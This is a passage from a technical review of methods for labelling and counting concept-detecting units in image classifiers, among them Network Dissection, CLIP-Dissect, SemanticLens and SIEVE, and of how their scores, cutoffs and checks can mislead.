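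They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. In the strongest range, formulas of up to three concepts had a mean IoU of 0.079 with the open-vocabulary masks, 0.070 with human masks and 0.065 with masks from an ordinary segmentation model. In the weakest range, the human masks had the highest mean IoU, at 0.219, compared with 0.212 for the open-vocabulary masks.

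Automatic masks can thus give about as good a fit as human ones. But the test used ADE20K's own labels as the concept list, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works for unusual concepts. IoU also depends on the masks used to compute it, so a slightly higher score doesn't prove that the formula describes the unit better.

Users should choose the concept list carefully because the segmentation model labels each pixel with the most likely concept from the group they supply. If the group contains "dog" but not "wolf", the model may mark wolves as dogs. Adding "wolf" can then change the mask for "dog" and the IoU of every dog unit. With human labels, adding a concept doesn't change the existing masks. A comparison of two networks should therefore use the same list, grouping and segmentation model for both.

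### Free-text descriptions

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes a description of each unit instead of choosing a label from a concept list. As Oikarinen and Weng explain in *CLIP-Dissect*, MILAN's developers collected people's descriptions of the images that most activate a unit, then trained a model to write such descriptions for new units. MILAN can describe things that no list includes, but it depends on human examples and may do worse on networks unlike those in its training data.

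MILAN's labels are often too general, such as "vehicles" for a unit that responds to buses. Their wording also varies. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, they include "green objects" and "green areas in picture", which a program that counts different strings would count as two concepts. Counting distinct concepts would require merging descriptions that mean the same thing, and the count would depend on how close in meaning two descriptions had to be to merge them.

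### How CLIP-Dissect labels a unit

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect labels units using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. It needs neither pixel labels nor human descriptions of units. One CLIP network converts images into vectors and the other converts text, and an image and a fitting text get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect takes any set of probe images and any list of words, and it works in three steps.

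1. CLIP converts every probe image and every word into a vector. The inner product of each image vector with each word vector gives a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per word. A high value means that the word fits the image.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each unit and image, the method averages the activation map into a single number. Each unit then has one value per image.
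3. For each unit, the method looks for the word whose column in P best agrees with these values. That word becomes the label.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the similarity measure used in the third step. Oikarinen and Weng tested four measures on the output units of a ResNet-50, with ImageNet's class names as the word list. Averaged over four sets of probe images, 10% of the units were labelled correctly with cosine similarity and 77% with SoftWPMI, the measure they introduced. Cosine similarity probably fails because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit.

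SoftWPMI stands for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It gives a word a high score if the word fits the images that activate the unit most and fits the top images of the layer's other units less well. Write p(t|x) for the probability that CLIP gives to word t for image x, with the probabilities of all words in the list adding up to one. Write wₖ(x) for the weight of image x for unit k. The fit of word t to unit k is

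F(k, t) = Πₓ [1 + wₖ(x) (p(t|x) − 1)]

An image with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect, and an image with weight 1 contributes p(t|x). Oikarinen and Weng set the weight to 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, let it fall evenly to 0.97 for the 100th, and ignore all other images. The score compares the fit with the average fit over all units in the layer:

SoftWPMI(k, t) = log F(k, t) − λ log F̄(t)

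Here F̄(t) is that average, and λ controls how strongly the score penalizes words that fit many units. The experiments use λ = 1, so the score is the logarithm of F(k, t) / F̄(t).

In a made-up example, a layer has four units. One has two top images, both of dogs, weighted 0.9 and 0.8. The other three respond to cats, horses and birds.

| Word | p(t\|x), first image | p(t\|x), second image | Fit to this unit | Average fit in the layer | Score |
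|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.221 | 0.070 | 1.15 |
| animal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 × 0.56 = 0.308 | 0.302 | 0.02 |

"Animal" fits the two images better, but it fits the other units' images almost as well, so the unit gets the label "dog".

### How good the labels are

The correct labels for hidden units are unknown, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect mainly on output units, where the correct label is the class each unit stands for. Of the 365 output units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, 267 have class names that also occur in Broden. Given the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 155 of these 267 units correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection named 117 correctly (43.82%).

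This result doesn't carry over directly to the hidden layers used in comparisons. Training pushes each output unit to respond to exactly one concept, whereas a hidden unit may respond to several or to none that has a name. An output unit also gives a single number for the whole image, so the test can't measure any benefit Network Dissection gets from using location.

Broden lacks most of the ImageNet class names, so for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Oikarinen and Weng used two text models to measure how similar in meaning each label was to the true class name. A score of 1 means identical.

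| Method | Probe images | Concepts | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | Free text | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.741 | 0.395 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

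CLIP-Dissect scores highest throughout, but no row uses Broden for both the images and the concepts, as Network Dissection does. Part of its lead therefore comes from more suitable images or words. The gap between the last two rows shows how much the score depends on whether the list includes the right word.

For hidden units, two evaluators looked at the ten top images for each of 500 units and judged whether the label matched. Oikarinen and Weng report good descriptions for 65.5% of the units. That figure is an average score that counts "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, so the share of clear "yes" judgements may be lower. The averages ranged from 0.410 for one late-middle layer of the ResNet-18 to 0.815 for the first layer of the ResNet-50. In a larger study, crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61.

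Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether the units' labels could predict the ResNet-50's output. For each image, they took the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's predicted class and guessed that class from the unit's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. All three are far better than chance, which is about 0.1% with 1,000 classes. Low figures are expected because the most influential unit often detects something other than the class itself.

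On the same hardware, CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection took more than 4 hours and compositional explanations took well over 14 hours.

### What CLIP-Dissect loses

Averaging the activation map discards location. In a 7-by-7 map, a unit with the value 49 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as a unit with the value 1 everywhere. CLIP also scores the image as a whole, so the method can't distinguish a unit that responds to a dog from one that responds to the lawn around it.

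The errors are easiest to see in early layers. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue. It completely missed a unit for white backgrounds. In a count by category, labels like "zebra" and "underwater" would add animal and scene units to the total for a layer that mostly detects colours and textures.

The label also describes only a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels fitted the top 0.1% of images in a unit's ranking well, but many of the images they sampled from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the labels.

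The method can label a unit with a word for something that appears in none of the probe images. With small CIFAR-100 photographs, which include no dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 output units for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species. This is useful when suitable images are scarce, but it also means that a word in the count may never have been tested on an example. CLIP must be able to recognize the subject, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail for specialized networks, such as those that classify astronomical images.

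### Turning the labels into a count

CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a label, even when the match is poor, so a count of its labels needs a cutoff. In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng set the cutoff at 0.16, the lowest SoftWPMI score for which the evaluators' average rating of the units above it is at least 0.75. By this standard, 69.7% of the units in the ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 77.8% of those in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet are interpretable.

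These percentages are the number of detector units divided by the total number of units, so they don't count unique detectors. They also can't be used to rank the two architectures, because the networks were trained on different images. With an average rating of 0.75, a quarter of the labels above the cutoff could still be wrong.

The layer average in SoftWPMI causes a less obvious problem. A unit passes the cutoff if its word fits that unit at least e^0.16 ≈ 1.17 times as well as it fits the layer's average unit. The paper doesn't discuss what this implies for duplicates, but it is easy to calculate from the formula. Suppose "dog" fits every dog unit in a layer 1.3 times as well as it fits the other units.

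| Share of the layer that detects dogs | Score of each dog unit for "dog" | Passes 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.23 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.18 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.15 | No |

The dog units are equally good in every row, but if they make up 40% of the layer, they fail or get another word that fits fewer units. IoU doesn't have this problem because each unit's score is independent of the rest of the layer. Wide layers tend to have many duplicates, so the effect could distort the comparisons people use the count to make.

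The number of distinct words also depends on the word list. With a long list, similar units can get different labels, as in Tětková's counts for vision transformers. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "chevrolet" that Network Dissection labelled "car". Changing the list also changes every p(t|x), because the probabilities of all the words must add up to one. A cutoff of 0.16 therefore applies only to the list, images and settings for which Oikarinen and Weng derived it.

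Comparisons of networks made this way should use the same probe images for all networks and one short list of concepts without synonyms, such as Broden's 1,197. A cutoff could come from shuffled data instead of human ratings. Randomly reassigning a unit's values to the probe images removes any link to the images' content but keeps the distribution of the values. If the layer average from the real data stays fixed, the score that only 5% of such shuffled units exceed is a reasonable minimum for a real label. This cutoff would have to be computed separately for each layer.

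### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also use models such as CLIP, but they first collect the images that activate a unit most and crop them to the part that matters for the unit. They then convert the crops into vectors and average them, which gives each unit one vector that represents its meaning. The cropping recovers some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect loses.

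The label is the word whose vector is most similar to the unit's. To correct for similarity that any text would have, they subtract the similarity to an empty text:

a = cos(unit, word) − cos(unit, empty text)

When comparing networks, the paper discards units with a score below 0.025. Elsewhere it uses a cutoff of 0 or 0.01, and it doesn't explain why the cutoffs differ. Unlike SoftWPMI, this score doesn't depend on the other units in the layer.

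With this method, they compare the last layers of two ResNet-50s, a VGG-13 and a VGG-16, all trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 that was trained longer has a larger share of units for whole animals and a smaller share for animal parts than the other ResNet-50. The VGG-16 likewise has a larger share of units for higher-level concepts than the VGG-13. These shares count units in each category, not distinct concepts. For example, 146 of the 2,048 units in the longer-trained ResNet-50 are labelled "dog", and all 146 count towards its share for animals. The comparison can't confirm or contradict the 2017 ranking.

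Dreyer and colleagues also propose measures that need no labels. A unit's "clarity" is the average similarity between all pairs of its top image crops. For "polysemanticity", they divide the crops into two clusters and measure how different the clusters are. "Redundancy" is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it. In studies with more than 218 participants, the measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

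By these measures, ResNets have clearer units than vision transformers. ResNet-101 has more redundancy than the narrower ResNet-18, which has more polysemantic units. The redundancy fits Network Dissection's finding of duplicates in wide layers. Clarity can't replace IoU, though, because a unit with consistent top images can still fail to detect a concept reliably, as the rotated "head" unit did.

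The measures also add to the evidence on dropout, which changed the mix of detectors in AlexNet. Dreyer and colleagues trained VGG-13 eight times per setting and found that dropout made units clearer but also more redundant. Dropout barely changed ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Clearer units that duplicate each other could raise the number of detector units without raising the number of unique detectors.

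The quality of the labels seems to depend on the network's architecture. Dreyer and colleagues generated images of each concept and measured how strongly the units with that label responded, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Broden's concepts, SemanticLens scored about 0.04 lower than CLIP-Dissect on two ResNets but 0.10 to 0.15 lower on three VGGs. A count based on SemanticLens could therefore make VGG look less interpretable because of the labelling method rather than its units. The choice of CLIP model mattered much less for CLIP-Dissect, whose average score over all five networks and three concept lists stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 with three different CLIP models.

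### Methods that test each label

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, present SIEVE, a method that labels units and tests each label. It keeps only units that respond much more strongly to some images than to others. It then clusters each unit's top images and uses CLIP to suggest two concepts for each cluster. An image generator produces pictures of each concept, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures that push the unit above its top 1% threshold.

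For the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the reported mean activation rate is 86% for SIEVE, 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. SIEVE's figure averages only the labels that passed the test, while the other methods' figures include all their labels. Without the test, SIEVE's rate is 73%, which is a fairer comparison and still clearly higher than the other two. On output units, its labels are about as close to the true class names as CLIP-Dissect's.

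SIEVE discards labels whose activation rate is below the average for all labels. This makes its output unsuitable for comparing counts between networks, because a network with poor labels has a lower average, so its labels pass more easily. Using the same minimum rate for every network, for example 80%, would solve this.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, do use a fixed minimum for confirming a label. They compare the labelled objects in images that strongly activate a unit with those in images that hardly activate it, and use a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts to find a label that separates the two sets. They then search Google Images for the label and confirm it if at least 80% of the results activate the unit.

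In an InceptionV3 network trained on ten kinds of scene, Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units in a dense layer, where units have no activation maps. Six of these 32 units share the label "snowy mountain", and three other labels each apply to two units, so there are 24 distinct labels. An earlier study with the same method confirmed 19 units in a ResNet50V2, but it used different training images, so the two counts can't be used to compare the architectures. Sen Sarma and colleagues don't report results for Network Dissection or CLIP-Dissect.

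Units that respond to almost anything can also pass their test. The unit labelled "fence" was active for 99% of fence images, but also for 78% of images found using other labels. A count based on confirmed labels also needs an upper limit on how often a unit is active for images found using other labels.

The table compares the methods by what they require and what kind of count they allow.

| Method | Human labels needed | Concept set | Uses location | Cutoff | Use as a count |
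|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, 2017 | Pixel labels on the probe images | Broden's 1,197 concepts | Yes | IoU above 0.04 | Unique detectors |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Only to train the segmentation model | About 1,800 concepts | Yes | IoU of 0.04 | Unique detectors, if the segmentation model is the same |
| Mu and Andreas | Pixel labels on the probe images | Formulas over 1,105 concepts | Yes | Left to the user | Detector units, but not distinct formulas |
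| La Rosa and Gilpin | Only to train the segmentation model | Formulas over any list | Yes | Left to the user | Detector units, if list and model are the same |
| MILAN | Descriptions of units' top images | Free text | Partly | Left to the user | Only after merging descriptions |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | None | Any word list | No | SoftWPMI above 0.16, for one set-up | Share of units, or distinct words from a short fixed list |
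| SemanticLens | None | Any word list | Partly, by cropping | 0.025, elsewhere 0 or 0.01 | Share of units in each category |
| SIEVE | None | Any word list | Partly, by cropping | The network's own average | Only with a fixed minimum instead |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | Object labels on the probe images | Wikipedia concepts | No | 80% of images found online | Confirmed units and their distinct labels |

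## Checking that counted units detect their concepts

Network Dissection counts a unit when its active region overlaps a labelled region by more than a small minimum. That overlap doesn't show whether a person would accept the label, how often the unit misses the concept, or whether the network uses the unit to classify images. Researchers have checked these things separately, often on only one or two networks.

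### Human ratings of the labels

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge Network Dissection's labels for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. For comparison, three workers wrote a short phrase describing each unit after seeing the image patches that activate it most. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if the workers disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters then decided whether the phrase was valid. In conv5, 194 of the 256 units had a valid phrase, and the main test used only these units.

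In the main test, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the unit's patches highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which. The table gives the average share of "yes" votes.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
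| Network Dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| – colour units | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| – texture units | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| – part units | – | – | 85% | 71% | 75% |
| – object units | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |
| – scene units | – | 50% | 53% | 29% | 86% |

Some of these figures rest on very few units. For example, conv1 has only two object units and conv4 only 14 scene units.

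The comparison favours the human descriptions, because each had already passed a similar vote. The test also leaves out the 62 conv5 units without a valid phrase, although Network Dissection may count some of them as detectors. On the other hand, the 194 rated units are about twice as many as the detectors in the AlexNet conv5 reports described earlier, so many of the rated labels probably had an IoU below the cutoff. Labels above the cutoff may have done better than 71%, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the votes on those labels separately.

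The differences between categories matter when comparing networks. In conv5, 39% of the votes on texture labels were "yes", compared with 75% for object labels. Self-supervised networks have mostly texture detectors, so a larger share of their counted units may have labels that people would reject. This is an extrapolation, because the raters judged only units from AlexNet trained with supervision.

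Fifteen patches also show only a unit's strongest responses. A conv5 unit is above its threshold at about 53,500 positions in Broden. Suppose the strongest 1,000 lie on lamps and the rest on windows. Raters would see 15 lamps and accept the label "lamp", although only about 2% of the active region is on lamps. The error would show up in the IoU, which can't be higher than the share of the active region that lies on the concept. The ratings and IoU therefore detect different mistakes, and a label that passes both checks is more credible than one that passes only one.

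### Precision and recall of a detector

Precision and recall measure how well a unit detects a concept. Precision is the share of the unit's active pixels that lie on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active. The made-up lamp unit from the earlier IoU example has a precision of 120 / 470 = 26% and a recall of 120 / 650 = 18%.

IoU depends only on these two numbers. If P is precision and R is recall, then

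1 / IoU = 1 / P + 1 / R − 1

For the lamp unit, this gives 1 / IoU = 1 / 0.255 + 1 / 0.185 − 1 ≈ 8.3, so the IoU is about 0.12. As the table shows, very different units can have the same IoU.

| IoU | Recall if precision is 100% | Both, if they are equal | Precision if recall is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 7.7% | 4% |
| 0.12 | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| 0.29 | 29% | 45% | 29% |

A unit at the cutoff may respond only to lamps but miss 96% of the lamp area, or it may cover every lamp but have 96% of its active region elsewhere. Both count as lamp detectors. Reporting each counted unit's precision and recall would distinguish the two cases, and the code's results files already contain the three pixel counts needed to compute them.

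Pixel overlap is a demanding test, since a unit can detect an airplane without its activation matching the airplane's outline. Bau and colleagues therefore also tested one unit on whole images in their 2020 study. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365 has an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". They used the unit's highest activation in each image, with a threshold of 23.4, to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other classes.

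This simple rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane images it accepts and the share of other images it rejects. That is impressive for a unit in a network trained without airplane labels. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If both rates are 85.6% and all classes are equally large, the rule accepts 14.4% of the other images, and only about 1.2% of the images it accepts show airplanes. If it instead rejects 99% of the other images, it must accept 72.2% of the airplane images to reach the same balanced accuracy, and still only about 13% of the images it accepts show airplanes.

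Unit 150 is therefore an "airplane detector" only in a weak sense. It responds much more strongly to airplanes than to most other things, but someone who used it alone to search a large photo collection would find mostly other objects. A count of detectors supports the claim that units respond preferentially to their concepts, but not the stronger claim that they reliably identify them.

### Two sanity checks for a score

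In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared IoU with other ways of scoring a label. They placed 18 metrics from 19 studies in one framework by describing each as a function of two lists, the unit's activations and the concept's labels across all inputs. They treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so what they call recall is called precision here, and vice versa.

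They illustrate the problem with six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds to pets and is active on only the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three active images, so both labels have perfect precision. Raters who see only the active images therefore can't tell which label describes the unit better, but the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

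Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks that apply to any score. Both start with a unit and its correct concept, then corrupt the concept's labels.

- **Missing labels:** remove a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too specific.
- **Extra labels:** add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too general.

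A useful score should fall in both cases. Here is the effect on the made-up lamp unit, ignoring the few extra labels that would land on active pixels by chance:

| | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Recall | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra labels don't change precision, and the missing labels don't change recall. IoU falls in both cases because it combines precision and recall.

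Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language networks. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table shows the percentage of real units whose score fell noticeably, for some of the metrics.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
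| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Inconclusive |

AUC measures how reliably the concept separates inputs that activate the unit from inputs that don't. WPMI is closely related to the score CLIP-Dissect uses, and whether it passes depends on its settings. Most failures occur with rare concepts, where the many inputs with neither the concept nor a strong activation dominate the score, whereas IoU ignores those inputs.

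IoU passes the checks, but correlation did better in another test. Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct concept is known, such as output units, and measured how consistently each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. IoU scored 0.81 and correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing each activation to "active" or "inactive", and that no single threshold suits all units. Network Dissection reduces activations in this way, using a fixed 0.5% share for every unit. The checks also test only the score itself, so they don't support 0.04 as the cutoff.

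### What the statistical guarantees assume

Earlier, the bound derived by Yan and colleagues gave the number of images needed to measure one IoU accurately. Network Dissection picks the best of many concepts, which makes errors more likely, because a concept can win through a lucky overestimate. To cover all the concepts at once, they divide the permitted error probability δ by the number of concepts |C|. With probability 1 − δ, every measured IoU is then within

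r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, where n is again the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and a probability of 95%, keeping r to 0.04 requires n to be about 3,370, instead of 1,150 for one concept.

The true IoU of the chosen label can still be up to 2r below that of the best label. With r = 0.04, this gap is 0.08, twice the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Reducing the gap to 0.04 requires about 13,500 relevant images for every concept. These are worst cases, so typical errors are probably much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to confirm a label whose IoU is only slightly above the cutoff.

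The bound assumes that the concept list is finite and that the probe images are an independent random sample from some population. Yan and colleagues regard these as mild conditions that Network Dissection meets. The second condition is doubtful for Broden, because the dataset combines five collections and leaves out rare labels. At best, the guarantee covers new images drawn from the same mixture, not photographs in general.

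They also propose giving each unit a set of possible labels instead of one. They relabel the unit on many resampled versions of the probe dataset and add labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers, for example, 95% of the results. A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. The theorem requires the right concept to be on the list of candidate concepts and to have a true IoU that exceeds every other concept's by a margin Δ.

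Many units won't meet these conditions. The unit for the corners of rooms has no correct label in Broden. Where a correct label exists, another label can score almost as high, which makes the margin very small. One unit described earlier scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain". If those were the true values, Δ would be 0.005, and the theorem would require about 860,000 relevant images to limit the error in a single run to 5%, but Broden has only 63,305 images.

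The proof also treats the resamples as independent repetitions, although they all reuse the same images. If the full probe dataset leads to the wrong label, most resamples will too. The label sets are therefore safer to read as a measure of stability than as a guarantee of correctness.

Stability varies greatly between networks. Yan and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the 2022 convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base. For the transformer, they arranged each unit's values by image patch to form an activation map.

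| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: resamples that give the most common label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of resamples | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: resamples that give the most common label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

In ConvNeXt-Base, it takes an average of seven labels per unit to cover 90% of the resamples, so a unit's label in any one run depends largely on chance. Network Dissection is much less stable than CLIP-Dissect for this network, though it is more stable for the other two. The number of unique detectors could still be fairly steady if label changes in different units cancel out, but a list of the concepts ConvNeXt-Base detects would be unreliable.

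### Units that respond to a missing concept

So far, a unit's concept has been something whose presence activates it, but a unit can also depend on a concept's absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a unit as one whose activation falls when the concept is added to an image. Such a unit can arise from a negative weight on the output of a unit that detects the concept, together with another input that keeps the activation high when the concept is missing.

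They tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet, using the last layer before the classifier. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activate it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activate the unit least. The table shows the average activation for the two convolutional networks.

| | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
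|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| With a least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random patches did in all 512 units of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. The effect is therefore common, but it may be weaker in ordinary photographs than these counts suggest, because Hesse and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation images for the most suppressive patches, and a statistically significant drop can be small for a given unit.

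In several examples from ResNet-50, features of one class activate a unit and features of a similar class suppress it. One unit that matters for recognizing border collies responds less when features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, are present. This probably helps the network tell the two breeds apart.

An overlap score misses this information because the mask contains only the unit's highest activations. A concept that suppresses the unit and a concept that has no effect on it both fall outside the mask, so both get an IoU near zero. Broden makes the border collie case worse by labelling both breeds as "dog". The unit loses recall for "dog" whenever it correctly stays inactive on a Leonberger, so a more discriminating unit can look like a poorer detector.

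Mu and Andreas's formulas can include "NOT blue", but this doesn't solve the problem. "NOT blue" means that the unit's active region rarely overlaps blue pixels, which doesn't show that blue lowers the activation. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the negated concepts, the units' average activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 those units averaged with random patches.

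They also tested whether suppression affects the network's predictions. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important unit in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 and pasted in eight of the patches that activate it least. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of this effect comes from new evidence for other classes, because a patch from another breed also activates units for that breed. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that only suppression could change the prediction, it changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

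### Removing units from the network

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's answer. The usual test is ablation, which sets a unit's output to zero without retraining the network and measures how much accuracy falls. Some studies, including *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), measure the fall in average accuracy. Bau and colleagues measured the effect on each scene class in their VGG-16, which has 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

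For every class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed recognition of that class on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images. The table shows the results for the ski resort example. Guessing would score 50% in the middle column, where the task is to say whether an image shows a ski resort, and 0.27% in the last column.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | Choosing among all 365 classes |
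|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminates the network's ability to recognize ski resorts, but overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so a test based only on average accuracy would make these units look unimportant. Results are similar for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowers accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 instead lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points.

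This is good evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class, but weaker evidence that it relies on the units in the count, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and looked at their labels afterwards. Labels such as "snow" and "mountain" make sense for ski resorts, but someone who already knows the class can often find a connection to the labels.

Units that matter for many classes tend to have a higher IoU, which is more general evidence, but a concept's size and frequency could partly explain this. Trees appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree unit is useful for many classes, and trees also cover enough pixels to allow a fairly high IoU. A more direct test would remove equal numbers of detectors and non-detectors with similar average activations and compare how much the network's performance drops.

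Bau and colleagues chose units by label in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images instead of classifying them. In one layer of a GAN trained on photographs of churches, they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. The network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood.

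In this case, the labels correctly predicted what the units do. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so units with a lower IoU for "tree" must also help to produce trees. The result doesn't automatically apply to classifiers, because a GAN's units help to create the picture, while a classifier's units respond to an existing picture.

### Comparison with other measures of interpretability

If the count measures interpretability in a broad sense, other measures should give similar results. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023) tested units with human participants. The conclusion in its title seems to conflict with the Network Dissection ranking, where ResNet and DenseNet come first and AlexNet comes last. ResNet and DenseNet have many more layers than AlexNet, and their final layers are wider.

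Both results can be true, because one concerns single units and the other a whole layer. A layer with 2,048 units can match more concepts than one with 256, even if its average unit is no easier to understand. The human test is also limited, since Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as similar to AUC, which often fails to detect when a label is too general. Still, the disagreement is another reason not to describe a network with more unique detectors as having "more interpretable units".

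Zimmermann and colleagues later developed an automated measure, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS). For each unit, it takes example images that activate the unit strongly or weakly and compares them with further images of both kinds. The score is high if visual similarity to the examples makes it easy to tell which of the further images activate the unit strongly. The method needs neither human raters nor a concept list, so a unit can score well without matching any concept in Broden.

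von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used MIS to study GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet. They removed single weights, whole filters or input connections, and retrained many of the networks afterwards. The correlation between MIS and the share of the network removed was 0.092, which they consider no significant relationship.

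For moderate pruning, this agrees with Frankle and Bau, who found that the number of concept-aligned units in a ResNet-50 stayed about the same. The two measures differ once a network stops working. Frankle and Bau's count fell as accuracy fell, but some of the networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned without retraining had high MIS values at 0.1% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

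They point out that this isn't necessarily a contradiction. A damaged network might do little more than separate images by colour. Its units would then be easy to predict, although its answers would be useless. MIS measures how predictable a unit's responses are, while the count includes only units that match a named concept. Neither measures whether the network uses its units to reach correct answers.

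Von Rad and Seuffert also found consistently low MIS values in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class. This was unexpected, because the images that strongly activate the "airliner" unit, for example, should mostly show airliners, which would make its responses easy to predict. In the three pruned networks they checked, a unit's MIS had almost no correlation with how accurately the network recognized that unit's class (below 0.09 in each). Since we know which concept each output unit is meant to detect, these low values are a reason to doubt MIS before doubting the units.
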